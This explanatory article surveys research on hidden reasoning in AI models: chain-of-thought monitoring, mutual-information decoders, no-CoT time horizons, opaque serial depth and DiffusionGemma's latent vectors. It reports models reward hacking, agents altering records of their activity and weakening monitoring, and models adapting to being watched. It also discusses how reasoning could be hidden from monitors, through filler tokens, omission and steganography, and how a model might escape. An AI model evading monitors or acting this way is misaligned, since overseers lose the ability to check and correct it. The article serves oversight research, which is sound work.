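# Hidden reasoning in AI systems: whether it makes oversight harder, and whether mutual-information objectives can keep it auditable

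## Written reasoning, hidden reasoning and mutual information

Hidden reasoning is the part of an AI model's reasoning that does not appear as text a person can read. Before a large language model answers a question or takes an action, it can write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought. It can also do some of the work in vectors, the lists of numbers its network computes to produce each word. Companies and government testers rely on the written reasoning for oversight because a plan to cheat or deceive often appears there before the model acts on it. As reasoning moves into vectors, they have less to read. Some researchers hope to keep reasoning readable by training models with objectives based on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

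### Reading a chain of thought

Users first got chains of thought by asking a model to think step by step, which improved its answers. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write at length before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with about forty authors from AI companies, universities and safety institutes, points out that a prompted chain is ordinary output, under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest. A reasoning model, by contrast, learns by reinforcement learning: it attempts a task, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a high-scoring answer. Usually nobody scores the chain, so it can contain things that training penalizes in the answer, including an intention to misbehave.

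A monitor is usually a second AI model that reads the first model's chain of thought, often along with its actions, and flags whatever looks suspicious. The developer can then block the response, substitute a safer action or pass the case to a person. This arrangement is typical for AI agents, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Models sometimes state the problem outright. Korbak and colleagues report that models exploiting a flaw in their scoring have written "Let's hack" in the chain of thought, and that models that follow instructions planted on a web page sometimes explain that they are moving money because the website told them to.

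OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used 13 evaluations across 24 environments to test how much a monitor can learn from a model's chain of thought beyond what its actions reveal. In some evaluations, the task is changed, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor must work out why the model's behaviour changed. In others, the problem has only a few possible solution routes, and the monitor must identify which one the model took. In the rest, the monitor must predict something checkable about the outcome, such as whether a piece of code cheats its tests. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. However, even the chain revealed little in a task about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Longer chains were generally easier to monitor. A small model that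 reasoned at length could match a large model that reasoned briefly, while leaving more for the monitor to read. OpenAI calls the extra compute this requires a monitorability tax.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons, one stronger than the other, why a chain of thought might reveal something about a model's reasoning even if nobody rewards the model for candour.

On hard tasks, the model may have to write out its reasoning. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, networks that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by passing vectors up through a fixed stack of layers. Information can move up the stack and across to later positions in the text, but it can return from a late layer to an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can carry out must therefore pass through the text at some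 point. The chain of thought serves as working memory, and because models learn language largely from people, they tend to use the words in it much as people do, so a human can follow them.

On easier tasks, the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning but often does anyway. Monitors can use this propensity too, but it can change. The model might learn that someone reads its chain of thought, or a length penalty might teach it to skip steps. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far depends on necessity and how much on propensity. This uncertainty is important because only necessity gives any assurance about a model with a motive to hide something.

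Even when a task requires a model to write out its reasoning, only some of that reasoning is guaranteed to appear in the text. The incriminating part might be short enough for the model to do silently, within a long and otherwise harmless chain. It is also an open question whether the most damaging actions need much reasoning. As models do more reasoning within their layers, fewer tasks require them to write it out. This shift appears in recent measurements by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, and in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026).

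Training on a model's chain of thought can make it a less reliable record of the model's reasoning. If developers reward chains that look safe, the model may learn to write safe-looking chains while reasoning as before. Developers who want to train for readability therefore have to reward something other than a monitor's approval.

### How reasoning leaves readable text

A reader can miss a model's reasoning because it happens inside a single pass of the network, because it is carried in vectors that the model feeds back to itself, or because the written text omits or disguises steps.

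A model produces each token in a single pass from its bottom layer to its top, and every model does some reasoning within that pass. To name the birthplace of a novel's author, for instance, it must first identify the author. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that recovered the intermediate answer to such two-step questions from the model's vectors. The number of layers limits how many steps a model can do in sequence during a pass, but it can do many in parallel. The paper also cites experiments in which models used meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, for extra computation on problems that split into parallel parts, and an overseer would learn nothing about that computation by reading the dots.

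Feeding vectors back removes the cap. Hao and colleagues, working at Meta, introduced a method for this called Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought. Normally the last layer's vector at each position determines a choice of token, and the next pass starts from that token. In Coconut's latent mode the vector itself becomes the next input. The model runs several such passes, each of which yields one latent state, and then returns to writing. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) sets out the contrast compactly. A model with a written chain draws each step $s_k$ from a distribution that depends on the question $x$ and the steps so far,

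$$p(s_k \mid x, s_1, \ldots, s_{k-1}),$$

whereas a latent chain computes one vector from the last,

$$h_k = f(h_{k-1}).$$

The latent chain contains no words, and training does not require it to contain any. Hao and colleagues start with problems that have written solutions and train the model in stages. At each stage, they remove one more written step from the front of the solution, put latent states in its place, and score the model on the remaining text. A latent state is useful to the model if it helps predict the later steps and the answer. Hao and colleagues note that the objective does not encourage the state to compress the step it replaced.

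Hao and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so their results show how latent reasoning can work more than how capable it can be. On GSM8k, a set of grade-school maths problems, the model got 34.1% right with latent states, against 16.5% with no intermediate reasoning and 42.9% with a written chain. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles they designed to require planning, it got 97.0% right with latent reasoning and 77.5% with written reasoning. Their explanation is that one latent state can hold several candidate next steps at once, while a written step has to pick one. In one puzzle, the most probable candidate after the first latent state had a probability of 0.33, but after the second, the model gave a probability of 0.87 to a branch that descended from a different candidate. When they trained the model on latent states from the start, without the staged curriculum, accuracy on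 GSM8k dropped to 14.4%, so the model needed written reasoning as a guide to learn to reason in vectors.

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a recurrent-depth model, which repeats a block of layers as many times as the user chooses before it emits a token. The model has 3.5 billion parameters but could use as much computation as a model with 50 billion. It still produces text, but it can do far more serial computation before each word. Geiping and colleagues see it as an advantage that the design can capture kinds of reasoning that are hard to put into words. Safety researchers see the same feature as the danger. Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (2026) describes their alarm in September 2026 at reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors,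 replied that the company is committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable.

Written reasoning can also mislead or say too little. A model can omit a step because it has already done the work inside its layers, or write a justification for an answer it had already reached. It can also encode its reasoning in the text. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes steganography, where harmless-looking words carry a second message, from linguistic drift, where the chain slides into jargon, mixed languages or ungrammatical fragments. (Some people call all of this "neuralese", but the taxonomy uses the word only for open-ended reasoning in recurrent vectors.) Readers can notice drift because the text makes no sense, while steganography gives them no such warning. Nobody mistakes the vectors in latent states for an explanation, and the practical question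 is how much information another program can extract from them.

### Entropy, mutual information and what a decoder's loss proves

Mutual information puts a number on that question. It starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty. If a reasoning step $S$ takes the value $s$ with probability $p(s)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s).$$

Suppose the model's next step is one of eight, all equally likely. Each has probability 1/8 and the entropy is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, which is to say that three well-chosen yes-or-no questions settle which step it is. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) Now let someone see the latent state $Z$. The conditional entropy $H(S \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about the step that remains for them on average, and mutual information is the reduction:

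$$I(S;Z) = H(S) - H(S \mid Z).$$

The mutual information is the full 3 bits if the state always determines the step, and zero if the two are independent.

For a real model nobody can compute $H(S \mid Z)$ directly. The state is a vector with hundreds or thousands of dimensions and hardly ever takes the same value twice, so there is no way to tabulate which steps go with which states. Researchers train a decoder instead. Given a state $z$, the decoder assigns a probability $q(s \mid z)$ to each possible step, and its loss on an example is $-\log_2 q(s \mid z)$ for the step that actually occurred. Blind guessing gives every step 1/8 and costs 3 bits. An average loss of 0.5 bits corresponds to giving the right step a probability of about 0.71. From that figure it follows that

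$$I(S;Z) \;\geq\; H(S) - \text{average loss} = 3 - 0.5 = 2.5 \text{ bits}.$$

This is the variational lower bound. It is only a bound because the loss mixes two things:

$$\text{average loss} = H(S \mid Z) + \mathbb{E}_z\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s \mid z)\,\|\,q(s \mid z)\big)\big].$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the decoder's probabilities are from the correct ones. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match. Experimenters see only the sum of the two terms, so they cannot tell how much each contributes. A loss of 0.5 bits might mean that the state leaves half a bit of uncertainty about the step, or that the state determines the step completely but the decoder predicts it imperfectly.

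A low loss on fresh examples is therefore good evidence that the state contains the information, but a high loss is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Suppose the state stores the step number in a code that the decoder is too simple to unscramble. The loss stays at 3 bits, so the bound is zero, even though the true mutual information is 3 bits. This is awkward for oversight because the most worrying states are the ones that no available decoder can read.

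The bound also suggests a way to train models. If the written steps come from a fixed data set, $H(S)$ is constant, so lowering the decoder's loss raises the guaranteed minimum by the same amount. In generative reconstruction, developers therefore train the latent states themselves so that a decoder can regenerate the matching written step. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) instead keeps the reasoning in text and rewards chains of thought for being informative about the model's own output, without a monitor in the training loop.

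A high score on either kind of objective may not mean that the model has worked out the reasoning step. In a maths problem, the question already determines the correct step. If the latent state keeps enough of the question, a strong decoder can work out the step itself, and the low loss then reflects the decoder's arithmetic rather than the model's. Mutual information does not distinguish between the two, because it counts everything that one could in principle work out from the state. A latent state that the model computes from the question alone can never carry more information about the step than the question does.

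Averages can hide rare events too. If one chain in a thousand contains a plan to sabotage the task, whether a given chain contains one has an entropy of only about 0.011 bits, so a decoder could miss every case and lose almost nothing on its score. A hidden vector can also hold more information than a written token. A token from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 entries carries at most 15.6 bits, while the vector that Coconut feeds back in its place has 768 numbers. A decoder could therefore recover a whole written step without showing what else the vector contains.

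### One sum, four tests

A decoder's loss measures decodability, and an overseer usually wants more than that. A simple problem from *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) shows how these demands differ. Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku. One weekend she finishes 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. How long did she spend on them? The worked solution has three steps: 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, and 30 + 40 = 70.

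Dilgren and Wiegreffe gave this to a Coconut model based on GPT-2 and checked which tokens in the model's vocabulary each latent state most resembled. The model answered 70. The closest tokens at three positions were 30, 40 and 70, in that order, so the state that yields 40 can be decoded.

To test whether the model needed that 40, an experimenter could replace the state with the corresponding one from a version of the problem with 9 sudokus, where it stands for 45. If the answer changes to 75, the model is making causal use of the state, meaning that its later computation depends on it. If the answer stays at 70, the state is readable but unused, and the model reached its total another way. Korbak and colleagues propose the same kind of check for written chains, in which the experimenter changes the text and sees whether the answer changes. Some states do go unused. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe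 cut the latent reasoning short on ProsQA and a similar logic test, they found that the models rarely needed any of it to give the same answers. This is hard to reconcile with the search that Hao and colleagues saw in those states.

Suppose the swap does change Carmen's total to 75. The state then passes the test of causal use, but the readable account may still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't match the computation that produced the answer. Perhaps the model copied the 40 from a leaked answer key among its files instead of multiplying 5 by 8. The decoder would still print "5 × 8 = 40", because its training data pairs that step with this state. The account would then omit the copying, which an overseer would want to know about. A faithful account requires knowing how the model got the 40 as well as how it used it.

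Honesty is a separate property, and means that the model reports what it takes to be true without aiming to mislead. Suppose the model correctly works out 70 but tells the user 60, because it expects a better rating if Carmen looks quick. A faithful account of its reasoning would include that decision, so an overseer who reads it can catch the lie. A model that miscalculates 5 × 8 as 45 and therefore reports 75 is mistaken but honest. A model can also be honest but unfaithful, if it describes the schoolbook method in good faith while its layers reach 40 in some way it cannot report.

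The same standard applies to any decoder that translates the states. If developers reward a decoder for explanations that people find convincing, it may learn to print the sum people expect, regardless of what the state contains. Monitors can also learn more from some channels than from others. When OpenAI's researchers asked models follow-up questions about their behaviour, monitors gained more from the new reasoning this prompted than from the replies alone.

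Mutual information between a state and a step bears directly on whether the step can be decoded from the state. It does not establish causal use, faithfulness or honesty, each of which needs a separate experiment.

It remains to ask whether reasoning outside readable text makes AI systems harder to oversee in practice, and whether objectives based on mutual information can keep such reasoning auditable. To be auditable, what a decoder or reader extracts from the reasoning must be what the model used, and it must be an honest account. Evidence on the first question comes from tests of frontier models, a text model of unusual design, and experiments in which researchers know what a model relied on and check whether a monitor could have detected it. Evidence on the second comes from the two training objectives, attempts to verify that models use their decodable states, and decoders that put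 internal states into plain language. A thought experiment about a translator that gives people the answers they expect raises doubts about honesty in particular. Meanwhile, companies keep building and releasing models, and several proposals address what they should have to report about hidden reasoning and how far they should limit it.

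## Frontier models that solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning

Before UK AISI had measured much of the change, it expected oversight to get harder. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities, and described more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate. They judged that oversight depends on properties that today's models happen to have, such as reasoning in text that people can read. The institute's summary of that work, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, warns that some of the loss could go unnoticed because nobody routinely tracks many of these properties. The institute has since tracked several of them in its pre-release tests of frontier models. In their report of 2 December 2026, Taylor and colleagues conclude that many are weakening, some faster than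 they had anticipated.

### Maths without written working

One such property is that models need to write in order to solve hard problems. Testers can check this by giving a model a maths problem and making it answer at once, with no chain of thought. They also need a scale of difficulty, and a common choice is the time a person would take. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, borrowed a method from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The experimenter estimates how long each problem would take a person, $t$, and fits a curve to the model's success rate:

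$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}.$$

The model's no-chain-of-thought (no-CoT) time horizon, $h$, is the value of $t$ at which it has a 50% chance of success. The exponent $b$ sets how quickly the success rate falls as problems get longer.

Greenblatt used another model, Claude Opus 4.5, rather than timings of real people, to estimate how long the median entrant in the AIME, an American maths contest, would need for each problem. A horizon in minutes therefore describes how hard the problems are. The model answers straight away and may take a shorter route than a student would, for instance by recognising a type of problem it met many times in training.

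UK AISI's results use a similar scale. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the December findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong contest student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The estimated limit for the models the institute had tested before was about 6 minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, posted on LessWrong by another team, reaches a compatible figure. It puts Astra's time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, and cites an earlier UK AISI estimate of 30 minutes for maths alone. The team ran Astra on 37 sets of tasks, told it to begin its reply with the final answer and then stop, and checked that it had used no hidden reasoning tokens.

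That range depends heavily on an assumption. Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the sets, which left too few failures to show where its success drops to half. Fitting the curve to the 31 sets with short answers gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The team then added ten imaginary sets of tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got 19 minutes. When it instead dropped the sets on which Astra's performance didn't vary, it got 9 minutes. A reader objected that the fitted curve didn't predict those failures, so the assumption needed other support. The team answered that Astra already does badly on some much shorter puzzles, and that a curve fitted to near-perfect scores isn't informative either. Both points seem right, and the existing tests are too easy to give a precise horizon.

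The horizon also varies widely by type of task. With no written reasoning, Astra got every question right in a test of up to ten look-ups in a row, each depending on the one before, but it solved only 31% of sudokus and 15% of KenKen puzzles, which are small arithmetic grids. Across the sets that allowed a separate estimate, the horizon ran from 15 seconds to 2.6 hours, with a median of two or three minutes. On the fitted curve with the 19-minute horizon, $b$ is about 0.55, so success declines slowly over a wide range of difficulty, and Astra reaches 80% success only on problems of about a minute and a half. The forty-minute figure therefore applies to contest maths and doesn't mean that Astra can do any forty-minute job without writing out its reasoning.

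In a smaller experiment that is more troubling for anyone who reads chains of thought, the team added a string of counting numbers to the prompt. With 500 numbers, Astra's score on competition maths rose by about 12 percentage points. Like the rows of dots in the previous section, the numbers contain no information about the problem but give the network room for extra parallel computation. The benefit was small or absent on most other tasks, and the score fell on one test of strategic scheming. Still, an agent writes thousands of harmless tokens during a normal job, and some of them could serve the same purpose without looking any different.

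### Leaving things out of the chain

A model can also write a long chain of thought and omit the part an overseer would want to see. UK AISI tested this by telling models to keep specified content out of their reasoning while they worked. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but had difficulty keeping it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The finding applies to models given explicit instructions, and the institute has no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

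The weakness over long chains agrees with work OpenAI published in March 2026 on what it calls CoT controllability, a model's ability to shape its chain of thought on request. Control fell quickly as models thought for longer. Several frontier models did poorly, which OpenAI took as good news because a model that cannot control its reasoning text when asked might also be unable to disguise it from a monitor. In two families of open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), larger models had somewhat more control, but the gains shrank as size increased.

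Models seem to adjust to an audience without being asked to. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. 凤凰网科技 also reports an OpenAI result that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored. Agents that write less aren't necessarily hiding something, but OpenAI's own evaluations had found that shorter chains of thought are generally harder to monitor, so the effect on oversight may be similar whatever the cause.

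### Where the two abilities come from

In OpenAI's lifecycle study of 10 November 2026, Jeffrey Wang and colleagues use no-CoT capability and CoT controllability as proxies for monitorability, and examine how each responds to pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Its result is called the base model, and developers judge it partly by its perplexity. If $L$ is the model's average loss in bits per token, computed in the same way as the decoder's loss in the previous section, then

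$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{L}.$$

A loss of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. At 2.5 bits the perplexity is about 5.7. OpenAI found that base models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence and describes a strong correlation between how well the base model predicts text and how much the finished model can do without writing out its reasoning.

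A plausible explanation is that human writing skips steps. A textbook may state a problem and then its answer, and a report may give a total without showing the addition. To predict the next number, the model has to do the missing work in a single pass, and pretraining rewards any improvement. Size may account for part of the correlation, because larger networks tend to predict text better and usually also have more layers. The distinction hardly matters to an overseer, since developers want both better prediction and larger models.

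OpenAI found that some architecture changes also improve reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. In the March results, by contrast, control fell as models received more post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. Both findings can be true, because the later one is only that reinforcement learning *can* raise control, and much may depend on which tasks developers train on. But the later finding means developers can't count on further training to keep chains of thought hard to manipulate.

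The study concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up. OpenAI calls its two proxies imperfect. No-CoT capability measures how much reasoning a model could leave unwritten, but monitoring depends on how much it actually leaves out. Controllability measures how well a model follows an explicit request to change its chain of thought, which might poorly predict what it would do for its own reasons. Either proxy could therefore rise for a while without any loss of monitorability.

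OpenAI also tested Astra's monitorability more directly and reported a "substantial decrease" from previous models, as quoted by The Stack, and significantly lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier paper by OpenAI researchers, had found that frontier models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 position paper on monitorability and then worked at OpenAI, responded to the Astra results by saying that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now". Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors.

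### Whether dangerous tasks still need written reasoning

The main argument for optimism is that a model can hide only the reasoning it can do without writing, and that serious harm takes more reasoning than that. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this argument in July 2025 in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They distinguished chains of thought that merely rationalise an answer from those that carry out the computation. In earlier experiments, models had left things out of their chains of thought, but mostly on tasks they could do without writing out their reasoning. When Emmons and colleagues made the bad behaviour harder, the models had to reason about it in writing, where a monitor could see it.

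*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measures how much reasoning a model can do without writing it out, using a puzzle whose number of steps can be set exactly. The model sees a star-shaped network with several branches of equal length running out from a central point. It is told which endpoint is the target and must name the first point on the branch that leads there. For example, if a branch runs from the centre through B1 and B2 to the target, B3, the model has to work back from B3 to B2 and from B2 to B1, then answer "B1". The branches all look alike from the centre, so the model can't identify the right one by looking only at the points nearby.

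They trained each model on puzzles of one length only and scored only the final answer, so that it could not learn a short version first and extend it. A model with $k$ branches to choose from is right one time in $k$ by guessing, so they rescaled accuracy into a skill score, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance. They counted a length $m$ as within a model's reach if

$$\max_{k}\big[\text{Skill}(k,m) - \tau(k)\big] \geq 0,$$

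where $k$ could be 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10, and $\tau(k)$ is the lowest score that rules out guessing at a significance level of one in 100,000. This is a generous standard. A model passes if it is detectably better than chance with any one number of branches.

Even so, the models could plan only a few steps ahead. A tiny transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch, learned to plan three steps ahead. GPT-4o and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open-weight model, reached five after further training on the puzzle. Only OpenAI could train GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues showed it a few solved examples with its reasoning switched off, and it reached seven. Scale helped models handle more branches much more than it helped them plan further ahead. When the researchers taught a model to write out the backward search, it solved 20-step puzzles after only 20 training updates.

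There are good reasons to doubt that the same limits hold for planning in general, though it would be very reassuring if they did. The ceiling applies to *discovering* a strategy when the only feedback is on the final answer. Models trained on six, seven or eight steps never got above chance, but models trained on five steps could solve puzzles of up to eight. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead, almost perfectly, because their training mixed short and long puzzles. Frontier models' training is much closer to this mix than to training on puzzles of a single length, because their data contains easy and hard versions of nearly everything. Xu and colleagues themselves say that deeper latent planning is possible and that their puzzles do not cover every kind of latent reasoning.

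Astra's results are another reason to doubt that the ceiling is firm. The model followed ten look-ups in a row without an error, and the test went no further than ten. This number is not directly comparable with the star-puzzle result, because following a chain forwards is probably easier than finding the right branch. No one can convert UK AISI's 40 minutes into a number of steps either, because a student may spend most of that time on false starts, or on several short calculations that a network could do in parallel. But an overseer who used the April experiment to estimate the limit of silent reasoning would have had little warning of the results that followed within the year.

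Readers of the Astra estimate disagreed about how much silent planning would be dangerous. One argued that even four minutes of human-level thought is enough for a model to wonder about escaping and to pick actions that look harmless but explore a way out, and that an agent could do this any number of times during a long task. Another thought 15 to 60 minutes was too little for ambitious plans, such as a model getting past good monitors to copy itself out of a company's systems, provided the company was competent and the model had not deliberately underperformed in the tests.

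The first reader's point about repetition needs a qualification, because in an ordinary transformer many short bouts of silent reasoning don't simply add up to a long one. The early layers can build on a late layer's conclusion only if the model writes something down. But what it writes need not be incriminating. A choice of file to open, or an innocuous remark about it, may be enough for the model to continue its reasoning. The need to write something down is therefore a weaker protection than the necessity argument seems to imply, though it still forces a long plan through output that somebody can inspect.

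The argument therefore now applies only to tasks that require many dependent steps and a high rate of success. UK AISI takes a similar position, that monitoring is still useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning. In its simulated tests, recent models evaded monitors that saw only their actions more often than earlier models did, but seldom when evasion took complicated steps. In real incidents so far, models' reasoning has been more legible than the trends might suggest. OpenAI's agents have tried to alter records of their own activity and to weaken the monitoring of internal work, and 凤凰网科技 reports that their reasoning remained transparent when they did. Those models may not have been trying to hide anything in their chains of thought. If so, the transparency reflects their propensities, which can change with the next round of training.

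### No new architecture required

In the interviews for *Loss of Oversight*, experts disagreed about whether designs that reason in vectors will replace those that reason in text. Evidence from 2026 suggests that written reasoning is at risk even if they don't, but the most striking result, the jump from 6 minutes to 40, is hard to interpret. As draganover notes, Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which is another name for the recurrent depth described in the previous section. If the reports are right, some of the jump may be due to a change in architecture, and we can't tell from the figures how much.

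Other evidence suggests that ordinary models can also reason without writing it out. Qwen3, which has no recurrent loop, learned to plan five steps ahead inside a single pass. OpenAI lists better pretraining separately from architectural change among the things that improve reasoning without a chain of thought, and its finding about control over the chain concerns training methods that developers already use on text models. A company can choose not to build a recurrent model, but it can hardly avoid lowering perplexity, because that is what pretraining does. Reasoning can therefore move out of the text gradually, in models that still write a chain of thought and look much the same to their users. Recurrence would speed this up by increasing opaque serial depth, the amount of consecutive computation between one readable token and the next.

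## DiffusionGemma: measuring how much reasoning a design can hide

Opaque serial depth is an estimate, based only on a model's design, of how much consecutive reasoning the model could do out of sight. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) introduced the measure at Google DeepMind in March 2026, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Three months later the company released DiffusionGemma, whose opaque serial depth depends heavily on a judgement about what counts as readable. The model produces ordinary text, but it also passes vectors from one round of drafting to the next. It has 28.6 times the opaque serial depth of the ordinary model its developers started from if those vectors count as unreadable, and 1.1 times if they count as readable.

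### How DiffusionGemma writes

DiffusionGemma is a text diffusion model. It starts with a block of noise and revises the whole block until it makes sense, instead of writing one token at a time. Its developers made it by retraining Gemma 4 26B A4B, an ordinary open-weight model, so the two are easy to compare. They wanted speed, and O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) announced in *DiffusionGemma* that the model generates text up to four times faster. It lost some accuracy, scoring 69.1% on problems from the 2026 AIME, compared with 88.3% for Gemma 4, according to its developers' *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026).

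The block, or canvas, begins as 256 random tokens. In each round, the network reads the whole canvas, along with the prompt and any finished text, and assigns a probability to each of the roughly 262,000 tokens in its vocabulary at every position. Later positions can influence earlier ones, which is impossible in a model that writes from left to right. The model then draws a token for each position, keeps the ones predicted with the most confidence, and replaces the rest with new random tokens. It repeats this selection every round, so it can discard a token it kept earlier. The rounds end when confidence is very high across the whole canvas and the model's top choices have stopped changing, or after 48 rounds. The canvas then becomes fixed text, and the model starts on the next one.

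If only the tokens went forward, the model would forget whatever it had worked out about the positions it hadn't settled, since those now hold noise. It therefore also passes on a vector for each position $i$,

$$s_i = \sum_v p_i(v)\, e_v,$$

where $p_i(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at that position and $e_v$ is the token's embedding, the vector that stands for it inside the network. If the model gives "red" a probability of 0.6 and "blue" 0.4, the vector is 0.6 of the embedding for "red" plus 0.4 of the one for "blue". A small extra network processes this mixture and adds it to the input of the next round. An overseer who saved the canvas after every round might find a random token at that position and no trace of either colour.

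### Counting the steps between readable points

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a model as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs, and count the operations along the longest path through it. Carmen's total from the first section, 10 × 3 + 5 × 8, takes three operations, but the two multiplications can happen at the same time, so its depth is 2. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because the circuit can add them in pairs, and adding $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$. Depth is therefore a measure of how many steps have to wait for one another, however much else happens in parallel. For a function $f$,

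$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{length}(P),$$

where $C$ ranges over the circuits that compute $f$, and $P$ over the paths through each one. (There is a limit on the size of the circuits, because otherwise a giant table of every possible input and its answer would make any function look shallow.)

The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest stretch of the circuit between points that a person can read. If Carmen's 30 and 40 appear as text before the addition, no hidden stretch is longer than one step. In an ordinary transformer every token is a readable point, so the depth is that of a single pass, no matter how long the chain of thought is. For Gemma 3 1B, a small model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of at most $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ on a text of $T$ tokens. This bound is 4,490 at the model's maximum length of 32,768 tokens, and halving the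 length would lower it by only eight. In a model like Coconut, by contrast, every latent state adds another whole pass to the depth.

These figures are upper bounds, since nobody can search every possible circuit, and they depend on what counts as one step. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) at the AI safety group Redwood Research propose a variant in which each step can do more. Redwood's figure for the same Gemma 3 model under this variant is 1,954. Comparing figures tells us little unless they were calculated in the same way.

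Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, made that comparison at Google DeepMind, for a context of 256,000 tokens. Gemma 4 26B A4B has a depth of at most 21,235. If DiffusionGemma's vectors are unreadable, a hidden path can run through all 48 rounds, and the bound is 608,016. If they are readable, the longest hidden path covers a single round and the bound is 23,571:

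$$\frac{608{,}016}{21{,}235} \approx 28.6, \qquad \frac{23{,}571}{21{,}235} \approx 1.1.$$

DiffusionGemma runs for at most 48 rounds but usually stops after 12 to 16. If depth falls in proportion, it is usually 7 to 10 times Gemma 4's. This ratio may be too low, because the software that calculated the bounds inflates the Gemma 4 baseline by counting a sorting operation that makes the model run efficiently but doesn't lengthen its reasoning. That helps explain why the larger Gemma 4 31B has a bound of only 13,750. The formula that Engels and colleagues derived by hand excludes the sorting and gives a ratio roughly equal to the number of rounds. But the ratio is close to 1 if people can read the vectors, so whether they can matters more than whether the ratio is otherwise 7 or 48.

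### Removing everything except a few tokens

To find out, Engels and colleagues threw away most of what the vectors carry. In one version of the test they kept only tokens with a probability of at least 0.03 and made all the others equally likely:

$$p_i'(v) = \begin{cases} p_i(v) & \text{if } p_i(v) \geq 0.03,\\[2pt] r_i/m_i & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $r_i$ is the total probability of the $m_i$ tokens below the threshold. They then built the vectors from $p_i'$. At most 33 tokens can clear that threshold at any position, and once the model is nearly certain, only one can. In another version they kept the eight most likely tokens, whatever their probabilities. They applied the restriction at every position in every round, and in both versions DiffusionGemma did as well as before on tests of coding, contest maths and graduate-level science.

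This is stronger evidence than a probe could give. A probe can find a readable word in a vector, but the model may still rely on other information there. Engels and colleagues removed that other information and the model still worked, so it didn't need it for these tasks. The restriction also puts an upper bound on how much information gets through the channel, whereas a successful probe only shows the minimum the channel carries. A developer could leave the restriction on permanently.

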